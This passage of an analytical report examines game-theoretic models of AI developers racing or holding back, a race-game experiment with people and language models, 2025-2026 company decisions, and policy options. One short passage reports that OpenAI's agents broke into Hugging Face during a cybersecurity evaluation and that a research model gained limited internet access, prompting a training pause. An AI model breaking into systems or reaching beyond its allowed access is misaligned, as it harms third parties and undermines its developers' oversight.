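Subtracting one from the other gives

*L* − *F* = π*V* − *I*.

The disaster term has cancelled out, so its size has no effect on whether a developer would rather lead or follow.

Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion, costs $20 billion to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The table shows Alder's expected payoff in billions of dollars for two sizes of disaster.

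| | Disaster costs each developer 500 | Disaster costs each developer 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder deploys first** | −40 | −140 |
| **Birch deploys first** | −100 | −200 |
| **Alder's gain from going first** | 60 | 60 |

Alder expects to lose money by deploying, but to lose even more if Birch deploys first. With the smaller disaster, a developer without a rival would deploy only if AGI were worth at least $150 billion. With a rival, Alder would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth at least $25 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the range. If the disaster costs $1,000 billion, the top rises to $275 billion while the bottom stays at $25 billion.

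Safety improves with time in this model, so the developers could get better odds by waiting. But as in ordinary preemption, each would rather deploy just before its rival, which pushes the date earlier until deploying first is worth no more than letting the rival do so. In the example, that happens when AGI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. With the smaller disaster, each developer then expects to lose $400 billion.

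### When the loss does not cancel

The cancellation occurs only if the follower would suffer the disaster anyway. If an unsafe AGI would ruin only the company that deployed it, Birch could avoid the loss by letting Alder go first, so neither would deploy until AGI was worth $150 billion. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

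The loss also matters if the danger depends on who deploys. If AGI is safe with probability π₁ when Alder goes first and π₂ when Birch does, Alder's gain from going first is

π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂).

Suppose a disaster costs $500 billion, and Alder believes that its AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and Birch's only 70 percent. Alder's gain from going first then rises from $60 billion to $110 billion. Tan calls the extra $50 billion a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the cost of a disaster, *D*, so a developer has the strongest reason to hurry when it fears disaster and thinks its rival's AGI is less safe than its own.

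The same formula shows when a developer does better by holding back. Suppose Birch would use the time it gained from Alder's restraint to make its AGI 95 percent safe. Going first would then leave Alder $15 billion worse off, so Alder should hold back. Alder would break even if Birch's safety improved by 12 percentage points when a disaster costs $500 billion, or by six points when it costs $1,000 billion. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint when restraint makes deployment safer. It has no such effect in the undercutting argument, because each developer there expects to delay its rival by only a moment.

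Comparing leading with following also leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose both developers make a single choice, and if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of going first and the other pays nothing. With the $500 billion disaster, the payoffs in billions of dollars are:

| | Birch holds back | Birch deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, −40 |
| **Alder deploys** | −40, −100 | −70, −70 |

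Alder should do whatever it expects Birch to do. Both firms deploying and both holding back are equilibria. If a disaster cost only $200 billion, deploying first would bring an expected profit of $20 billion, and both firms would deploy whatever each expected the other to do. Mutual restraint becomes possible once a disaster costs more than $300 billion.

According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas his describes a race in which each side already expects the other to press on.

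Much of Tan's argument depends on that expectation. Tan predicts, for example, that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that made everyone more fearful, would not slow the race by itself. In the single-choice game, by contrast, a warning that raised both developers' estimates of *D* from $200 billion to $500 billion would make restraint possible, but each would still have to trust the other to hold back.

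### How long one decision-maker should wait

For a developer without a rival, the best time to deploy depends on how quickly safety improves and on the risk of other catastrophes in the meantime. Suppose one decision-maker can at any time build a superintelligent system, meaning an AI far more capable than people. A safe system would protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, and an unsafe one would end humanity. The decision-maker wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives until deployment and that the deployed system is safe.

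Let *b* be the yearly hazard from other catastrophes, *p* the chance that a system built today would be unsafe, and *s* the rate at which that chance falls. Building the system after *t* years succeeds with probability

e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*st*)).

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe system by a larger percentage than the background hazard takes away. If the background hazard is *b* per year and the danger from the system falls at a yearly rate *s*, the best time to build is when that danger has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *s*). The table assumes that the danger from the system starts at 20 percent and falls by about 10 percent a year.

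| Yearly background hazard | Acceptable danger at deployment | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1% | 30 years |
| **1%** | 9% | 8 years |
| **5%** | 33% | None |

A decision-maker acting in humanity's interests might use the first row. A company concerned with its own survival also considers the chance that it will go bankrupt or lose to a rival, which could easily be 5 percent a year. It may therefore deploy immediately when humanity would be better off waiting for decades, even if the disaster would destroy the company too.

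The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) studies the same timing problem from the standpoint of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

This kind of calculation can include a rival only as one more fixed hazard. But a real rival might slow down if it saw the company slow down, and then the company would lose less by waiting than the table implies.

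### Racing, or keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, Alder and Birch, that respond to each other. The state of the game is Alder's capability, Birch's capability, and a safety threshold, which is the highest capability that current safety work can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*. Each firm chooses how fast its own capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change that speed at any time. At full speed, a firm's capability grows faster than the threshold.

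The firms face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, both risk losing all future profits. This hazard depends only on the more capable firm, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the only reason to slow down.

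Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing:** a firm develops at full speed in every situation.
- **Pacing:** two firms level with each other at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does. A firm that falls behind develops at full speed to catch up. A firm that is ahead either waits for its rival or keeps racing, whichever pays more.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.4 a year, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, so joint progress at full speed raises profit by 0.3 a year. Safety advances at half speed. If both firms pace from a tie at the threshold, their profits grow at 0.15 a year and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow at 0.3 a year but the firms face a constant hazard λ. Measured in years of current profit, the values are

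Pacing: 1 / (0.4 − 0.15) = 4

Racing: 1 / (0.4 − 0.3 + λ) = 1 / (0.1 + λ)

Racing and holding back are worth the same when the hazard λ is 0.15, or about a 14 percent chance of disaster in a year. Racing adds 0.15 to the growth rate of profit, and a hazard of that size cancels the gain. Racing is worth 5 at a hazard of 0.10, which is better for both firms than holding back, and 3.3 at a hazard of 0.20, which is worse for both.

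This comparison doesn't settle what the firms will do, because neither can choose the joint outcome. Suppose the hazard is 0.20 and each firm has to commit to one speed forever. Alder's payoffs are:

| | Birch paces forever | Birch races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder paces forever** | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| **Alder races forever** | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Alder does better by racing no matter what Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Each ends up with 3.3, although both could have had 4.0. If Birch races, slowing down doesn't make Alder any safer, because Birch's capability alone exposes both firms to the hazard.

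This changes if the firms can respond to each other. If Alder speeds up and Birch immediately does the same, Alder gets 3.3 instead of 5.0, so it prefers to keep pacing. Pacing is then an equilibrium, but so is racing, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by holding back.

With these numbers, the hazard above the threshold determines which of the two strategies can be an equilibrium:

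| Hazard a year | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.15** | Racing only | Each firm can guarantee itself more than pacing would bring |
| **0.15 to 0.25** | Racing or pacing | Each firm does best by matching its rival |
| **Above 0.25** | Pacing only | A leader at the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did |

The upper limit comes from a firm that is slightly ahead, which controls the danger as long as it leads. It loses half of the growth from its own progress, or 0.25 a year, by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety, so it slows down if the hazard exceeds that rate. In general, the two limits are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard rises as capability moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

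A separate race game, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), has the same pattern. Always developing unsafely is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and always developing safely is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria.

Faster safety work also favours pacing, because keeping to the threshold then slows growth less. If safety advances at 0.8 of full speed, the limits drop from 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.06 and 0.10. In Gan's racing model, by contrast, better safety methods lead developers to speed up, which cancels part of the benefit.

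Pacing is harder to start once capability is well above the threshold, because the firms would have to pause, giving up growth while the danger from their existing models continued. At a hazard of 0.20, two firms that are level will pause only if safety can catch up within about seven months, and will otherwise keep racing. If today's models are already far beyond what safety work can handle, firms following the pacing strategy may therefore end up in a race.

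The model also makes restraint easier by assuming that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so one might believe it was keeping pace while the other saw it racing. It also includes only two firms. A third that raced regardless would expose the others to the hazard even if they agreed on everything.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

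Pacing depends on a rival's quick response, but a rival can't respond to progress it hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival continues to develop only as fast as safety advances. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead that it can keep even if both race from then on. If the rival takes a year to find out and safety advances at half the speed of racing, that lead equals six months of full-speed development.

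In the example with a hazard of 0.20, secret racing is worth

5 − 1.67 × e^(−0.2*L*),

where *L* is the lag in years. This is 3.3 with no lag, the same as open racing, and approaches 5 with a very long one, as if the rival never responded. It passes 4, the value of pacing, at about two and a half years. The longest lag that allows pacing depends on the hazard:

| Hazard a year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
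|---|---|
| **0.15** | None |
| **0.16** | 5 months |
| **0.18** | 16 months |
| **0.20** | 31 months |
| **0.22** | 52 months |
| **0.25 or more** | Any |

At a hazard of 0.25 or above, racing isn't worthwhile even if the rival never finds out. Just above 0.15, a few months of secrecy are enough to make pacing impossible. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about four months before their general release, so lags of this length occur. But the growth rates behind the table are invented, so the table shows how strongly the answer depends on the hazard, not how much secrecy the real industry could tolerate.

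The tolerable lag is probably shorter in practice, because developers use hidden AI models for research, which could make a secret lead grow faster than the theoretical model allows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, reveal their internal progress before deployment. A firm that gave up secrecy would lose the chance to cheat, but its rival would have less reason to race.

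### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Only advancing the technology creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they can keep earning profits from the technology they have.

A firm level with its rival wants to continue as long as the rate at which progress raises its profit is higher than the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises profit at a rate of 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from the technology becoming more valuable and 0.5 from the firm taking business from its rival. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 each year, it reaches 0.8 after about three and a half years.

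If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, because overtaking a firm that has stopped isn't worth the danger. The more advanced firm might stop as early as about 1.9 years, which is when it would stop if its rival had made no progress.

Firms that can observe each other perfectly eventually stop racing, but they may stop much too late. The chance of disaster is 44 percent by the earlier date and 78 percent by the later one.

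Slow detection can remove the limit. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's progress still endangers both. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although both stop in other equilibria.

How slow detection must be to sustain endless racing varies widely. In another of the paper's examples, with a constant hazard of 1 a year and a discount rate of 0.1, endless racing is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. With a hazard of 0.6 and the discount and profit rates from the pacing example, the threshold is 18 months. Firms have more reason to risk stopping first when they are patient and the technology is very dangerous.

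Firms may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each rival is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it will continue whatever happens. If the hazard is again 1 a year and detection takes two years on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- **Below 9 percent:** rational firms race forever in every equilibrium.
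- **From 9 to 17 percent:** they may all stop immediately or all race forever.
- **Above 17 percent:** endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

These levels of trust are low because a hazard of 1 a year is extreme. If the hazard is 0.6 a year, the discount rate is the higher one and detection takes six months, firms need to be at least 57 percent confident in each other to avoid endless racing.

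Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is low. A firm that expects to learn its rival's decision quickly can keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. Suppose the hazard is 1 a year and each firm believes there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. Both could agree to stop at once if detection took three years, but not if it took one. Stopping becomes possible again when detection takes less than about six months, because the risk of stopping first is then low enough for a firm to accept.

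### Which assumptions lead to racing or restraint

Both models assume a disaster that hits everyone equally. They differ most in whether one firm's restraint changes what the other does. In Tan's race, a developer that waits only loses the lead to its rival, which deploys a moment later at almost the same risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival can see a slowdown and match it, so restraint can bring a long period without danger.

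The size of the danger affects firms' decisions only if holding back can reduce it. Even then, firms hold back only if the danger is large compared with the profit from going faster. Two firms that respond to each other instantly will still race if they think the danger is low, and nothing in these models ensures that they estimate it correctly.

Companies can also hold back more easily if falling behind isn't permanent. In Tan's analysis the follower gets nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it still earns profits and can catch up. Ordinary model releases look more like Fudenberg and Koh's case, because rivals see them at once, customers keep switching, and several companies earn money at the same time. An internal research breakthrough that gave one company a permanent lead would be closer to Tan's case, since rivals might not see it coming and would have no later chance to respond.

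How a higher hazard affects firms can depend on whether the danger ends when they stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, it does, so a higher hazard makes firms stop sooner. If the danger persisted after they stopped, firms would weigh the gain from continuing against only the additional danger it created. Firms already likely to lose everything would have less to protect, so a higher hazard at every level of technology could make them race for longer.

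The industry could also move from one case to the other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to keep developers calm while AGI is far away, but to set off a sprint once one of them is close to it. If developers expect that sprint, each has a reason to get ahead before it starts, which makes restraint harder even while AGI is far away.

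## Whether developers behave as the models assume

The models of racing and restraint assume that developers estimate the danger, watch their rivals and choose the option with the highest payoff. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on people and on AI models in a simple race game. Companies are harder to test because there are few of them and they publish little. But several of their decisions between December 2025 and November 2026 show whether they acted as profit-maximising companies would.

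### A race game with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online to play rival companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

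A winner that had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The table shows average earnings in points for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
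|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 |

After the first round, the 338 players chose Unsafe an average of 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. A separate gambling task had measured players' attitudes to risk beforehand, and these didn't predict their choices.

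This seems to count against models in which the size of the danger decides whether firms race, but some Unsafe play makes sense even when constant Unsafe play would be ruinous. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the prize outright and raises expected earnings from 59 points to 99, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the most dangerous group. Two players who each try to stay half a step ahead can then escalate.

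The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This resembles the matching that sustains both racing and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe. Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading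 them as cause and effect.

Only some of these findings apply to companies. A setback in the game hit only the winner, so a player could avoid it by losing, whereas a shared catastrophe would hit the loser too. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself increased risk-taking. The players were also strangers who had a few pounds at stake and saw each other's choices after every round. The result is better evidence that people copy a rival they can see than that directors would ignore a danger to their company.

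### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The next table compares how often five of these models and the human players chose Unsafe.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
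| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| **Humans** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested separately, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. So some models respond to risk much more than people do, while others hardly respond at all.

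A model with a human-like average can still play quite differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but its next move is only weakly related to its rival's last one. Each model also tends to repeat a narrow range of patterns, while people vary widely. When the researchers sorted the races played by people into four types, 39 percent fell into a type that opened cautiously, compared with 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's races.

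The prompt also had a large effect on play. Describing a model's imaginary executive as very willing rather than very unwilling to take risks raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may also not fully understand the game. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models in the table may do better, but Pham and colleagues report this full check only for Qwen.

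These results show how particular AI models responded to particular prompts. They are poor evidence about how companies behave, because boards, investors and staff all influence a company's decisions and often disagree.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, in the middle of that month's cluster of releases. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to *The Information* and *The Wall Street Journal*. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

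A profit model predicts this kind of response. In the marketplace data, a leading developer that falls a few months behind in capability loses about half its share. By postponing advertising, OpenAI gave up some early revenue to protect the customers on whom its later revenue depends. It was also losing money and needed investors to believe it would keep growing. A sense of mission could lead to the same response, if managers believed the world would be safer with OpenAI in the lead.

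The episode is weaker evidence that a rival can change a release date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped with GPT-5.2 but were not the reason it came out that week. The memo was also about products, so it doesn't show whether safety work lost staff or compute, the main concern in models where speed and safety share a budget.

### Anthropic's revised safety policy

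Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A third version dropped that commitment in February 2026 and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. The company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

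According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic has similarly argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. It therefore proposed a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model should reason this way if it expects its rival to race whatever happens, because pacing alone would reduce its profit without making anyone safer. A company interested only in profit would therefore drop the commitment, and so would one interested only in safety if it thought that stopping would hand the lead to a more careless company. We can therefore infer from the revision what Anthropic expected of its rivals, but very little about its motives.

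Many people in the industry share that expectation. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all developers together.

### OpenAI's pauses

The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that frontier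 training now ran without live internet access.

An 11-day pause is expensive, but a leading developer can afford it. If all of a typical leading developer's models came out 11 days later relative to its rivals', its share would fall from 27 to about 25 percent by the marketplace estimates. If OpenAI lost the same proportion of its revenue, it would lose about $1.3 billion over a year at its rate of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The true cost was probably lower, since ChatGPT subscribers switch less readily than the marketplace's customers. On these figures, the pause would pay for itself if it removed a 10 percent chance of an incident that would cost OpenAI $13 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

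So a profit model can explain this case too. An AI model that escapes during training harms its developer's reputation and may damage the developer's own systems. The developer bears much more of that loss than of a disaster that hits everyone equally, so it has a stronger reason to be careful. Concern for the public or fear of regulators would also have led OpenAI to pause. The change to internet access at least suggests that OpenAI used the time to fix the problem.

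The developer chose when to stop and when to resume, so its rivals couldn't rely on the pause when making their own plans. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

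### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining is harder to explain as damage control, because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that the delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, would give the company time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related work.

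How much Anthropic gave up depends on how much of the six weeks it ultimately loses. If its models came out six weeks later than its rivals', a 27 percent share would drop to about 21 percent. If they came out only two or three days later, the share would barely change.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group simulated how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, and compared the dates with and without the delay. The small setback is plausible because final training runs use a small part of research compute. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the setback, and nobody can yet check it against the rapid progress it is meant to predict.

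Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research could matter more if the company keeps to it. Gould and Bostock use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The dangerous capabilities and the next product may be delayed by different amounts. A new Claude model could reach customers six weeks late even if the underlying research was delayed by only a few days. The commercial loss is therefore somewhere between almost nothing and several percentage points of market share.

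The simplest race models predict no delay at all. In Grossman and Shapiro's, the leader spends more than the laggard, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as the company winning the race. But a company can profit from delay in ways that those models leave out:

- **Limited compute:** Anthropic had been paying high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter, so postponing a large training run could free chips for customers. This fits the timing, but it doesn't explain why the company would move so many staff to safety work.
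- **Reputation:** Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down. If good researchers are scarce, visible caution could pay for itself. It may also keep existing staff, since Anthropic told Fortune's readers, through a blog post the magazine quoted, that many of its employees had signed the July statement.
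- **Regulation:** Amodei presents the company's measures as first steps towards rules that he wants to apply to every frontier developer. A company that adopts such rules early loses less if the law later binds its rivals as well.
- **The share sale:** Karpf pointed out that Amodei's September call for a slowdown came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. By 30 November the company had already listed, so the sale can't explain the later delay, although managers still had reason to care about the share price.

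The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. They rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading after the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much, although one morning's trading also reflects other news.

Anthropic's mission is still a credible explanation for the delay. The delay is consistent with the narrower promise the company kept in February, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Anthropic may have given up little by delaying, in which case even a weak motive would have been enough. The delay counts against models in which a developer always goes at full speed, but a developer that cares only about profit could have made the same choice to protect its reputation.

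### What outsiders cannot see

A developer's beliefs about the prize and the danger are the hardest part of these models to check. Karpf notes that Anthropic promotes a total market of $30 trillion, but that figure isn't what the company expects to gain by arriving first. A company that sees a modest prize and little danger may choose the same budget as one that sees an enormous prize and great danger, though the two would react very differently to a warning or a new rule.

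Outsiders also can't see companies' internal capabilities. If Anthropic's next model wasn't ready for pretraining in November, the delay set the company back less than it appears, or not at all. Outsiders can't see safety budgets either, because the accounts combine safety with other research. And they probably hear about more of the restraint than of the haste, since companies announce their pauses, while the code red became public only through a leaked memo.

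Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. Such figures for the months around Anthropic's delay would help explain the delay. A rise in the customers' share would point to limited compute, and a rise in safety research would support the reasons Amodei gave. If capability research kept its share, the delay mostly moved compute from one training run to other experiments.

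Evaluators working inside the companies could supply some of the missing facts. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could record whether a postponed run was ready and what had to happen before it could start. A company waiting for better security should resume when the security is good enough, whatever its rivals do, while one mainly watching the competition should resume sooner if a rival releases a strong model. Telling the two apart would take many such episodes, ideally including some where the company was behind and short of cash, because that is when it has the most to lose by waiting.

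## What the models imply for policy

A government can try to change how much developers spend on research, when they release their models, or what they know about each other. Developers can undo part of the effect by adjusting whatever the government leaves alone.

### Limiting compute or changing its price

Making compute scarcer is the most direct way to slow research. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this always delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer on arrival only if the number of developers is above a critical number. In the earlier example, cutting resources by 90 percent raises the chance of doom on arrival from 27 to 31 percent with two developers, and lowers it slightly with eight. A regulator would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, and that depends on what the companies privately think the prize and the disaster are worth.

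*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects the danger from AI. Developers in the model split their spending between performance, which wins customers, and safety. If the developers are alike, a higher price reduces the danger only if performance depends on compute more than safety does. Suppose a tax makes every developer buy half as much compute for each purpose. If the elasticity with respect to compute is 0.8 for performance and 0.5 for safety, performance falls by 43 percent and safety by only 29 percent, so safety increases relative to performance. If the elasticities are reversed, the tax makes the industry more dangerous. Nobody has measured the elasticity for safety well enough to know which case applies.

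A government could instead subsidise safety. In the same model, a big enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often raises the danger. Subsidies that improve safety methods across the industry avoid this problem, but Gan finds that racing developers cancel out 26 to 34 percent of the gain by going faster.

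### Fewer developers, or a public one

Gan finds that fewer developers would usually mean less danger, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Polborn's earlier model implies the opposite. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent when there are two developers instead of three, each with its own compute. That resembles closing a company down. Gan doesn't model a merger, which would leave a larger company with the compute of both.

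Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and give those that remain more resources. This follows from the model, in which extra resources make AGI safer on arrival only if there are few developers. But the government would be creating and subsidising a protected oligopoly, which would be hard to undo if the model turned out to be wrong.

The same researchers see merit in a public developer that puts safety first. Suppose three equal developers share the industry's resources in the earlier example. If all are private, each puts about 32.5 percent into speed, which is also the chance of doom. If one is public and puts only 20 percent into speed, the chance of doom falls to 29 percent. Losing to a careful rival is less frightening, so the private developers slow down too, but only to 32 percent. Nearly all the benefit comes when the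 public developer wins, which happens only 24 percent of the time because it is slower.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three racing developers cuts its research and the other two can respond. All three start with a research share of 50 percent and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
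|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A developer that limits itself alone achieves only 27 to 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of that effect comes from removing the developer's own part of the danger. In the first row, the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals hadn't slowed at all.

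Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible commitment by one company, because in their model competitors respond by slowing down, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the number of developers and the size of the prize. With two developers, the rival always slows a little. With three, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's existing business, and with four the threshold is eight times. Otherwise they speed up. So a unilateral pledge is more likely to slow rivals when there are fewer developers.

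A voluntary agreement among all the developers has a different weakness. If everyone adopted the common research share, each would gain by secretly exceeding it, so someone has to check. What the inspector must observe depends on how the government writes the rule. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares several proposals from the AI Futures Project:

- **Compute floors** would reserve, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. An inspector must be able to classify what each chip is doing.
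- **A lag on research models** would make capability researchers use a model that is, say, nine months old. An inspector must know which model they are using.
- **A risk ceiling** would limit each company to perhaps a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a month. Outside assessors must be able to estimate the danger itself.

The first two control how fast developers go, but the resulting danger is uncertain. A ceiling on monthly risk would control the danger directly, though no one could be sure how long the delay would be. I think the first two are more practical for now, because inspectors can at least check computer records, whereas assessors could easily disagree about a monthly risk by a factor of ten.

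### Standards and taxes on releases

Qi compares ways of making firms release later. In the example, the first firm gets 70 percent of the market, and the models do less harm as their quality improves. Qi assumes both firms release at the earliest date, but as explained earlier, the second firm does better by waiting. The next table corrects for this. Its last column uses Qi's measure of benefit, which is the models' value to customers minus the harm they cause, in today's money.

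| Rule | Releases after | Quality | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.38 and 2.40 years | 0.32 and 0.91 | 0.06 |
| **Tax equal to the harm** | 0.78 and 2.54 years | 0.54 and 0.92 | 0.41 |
| **Minimum quality of 0.46** | Both 0.61 years | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| **Minimum quality of 0.63** | Both 1 year | 0.63 | 0.33 |
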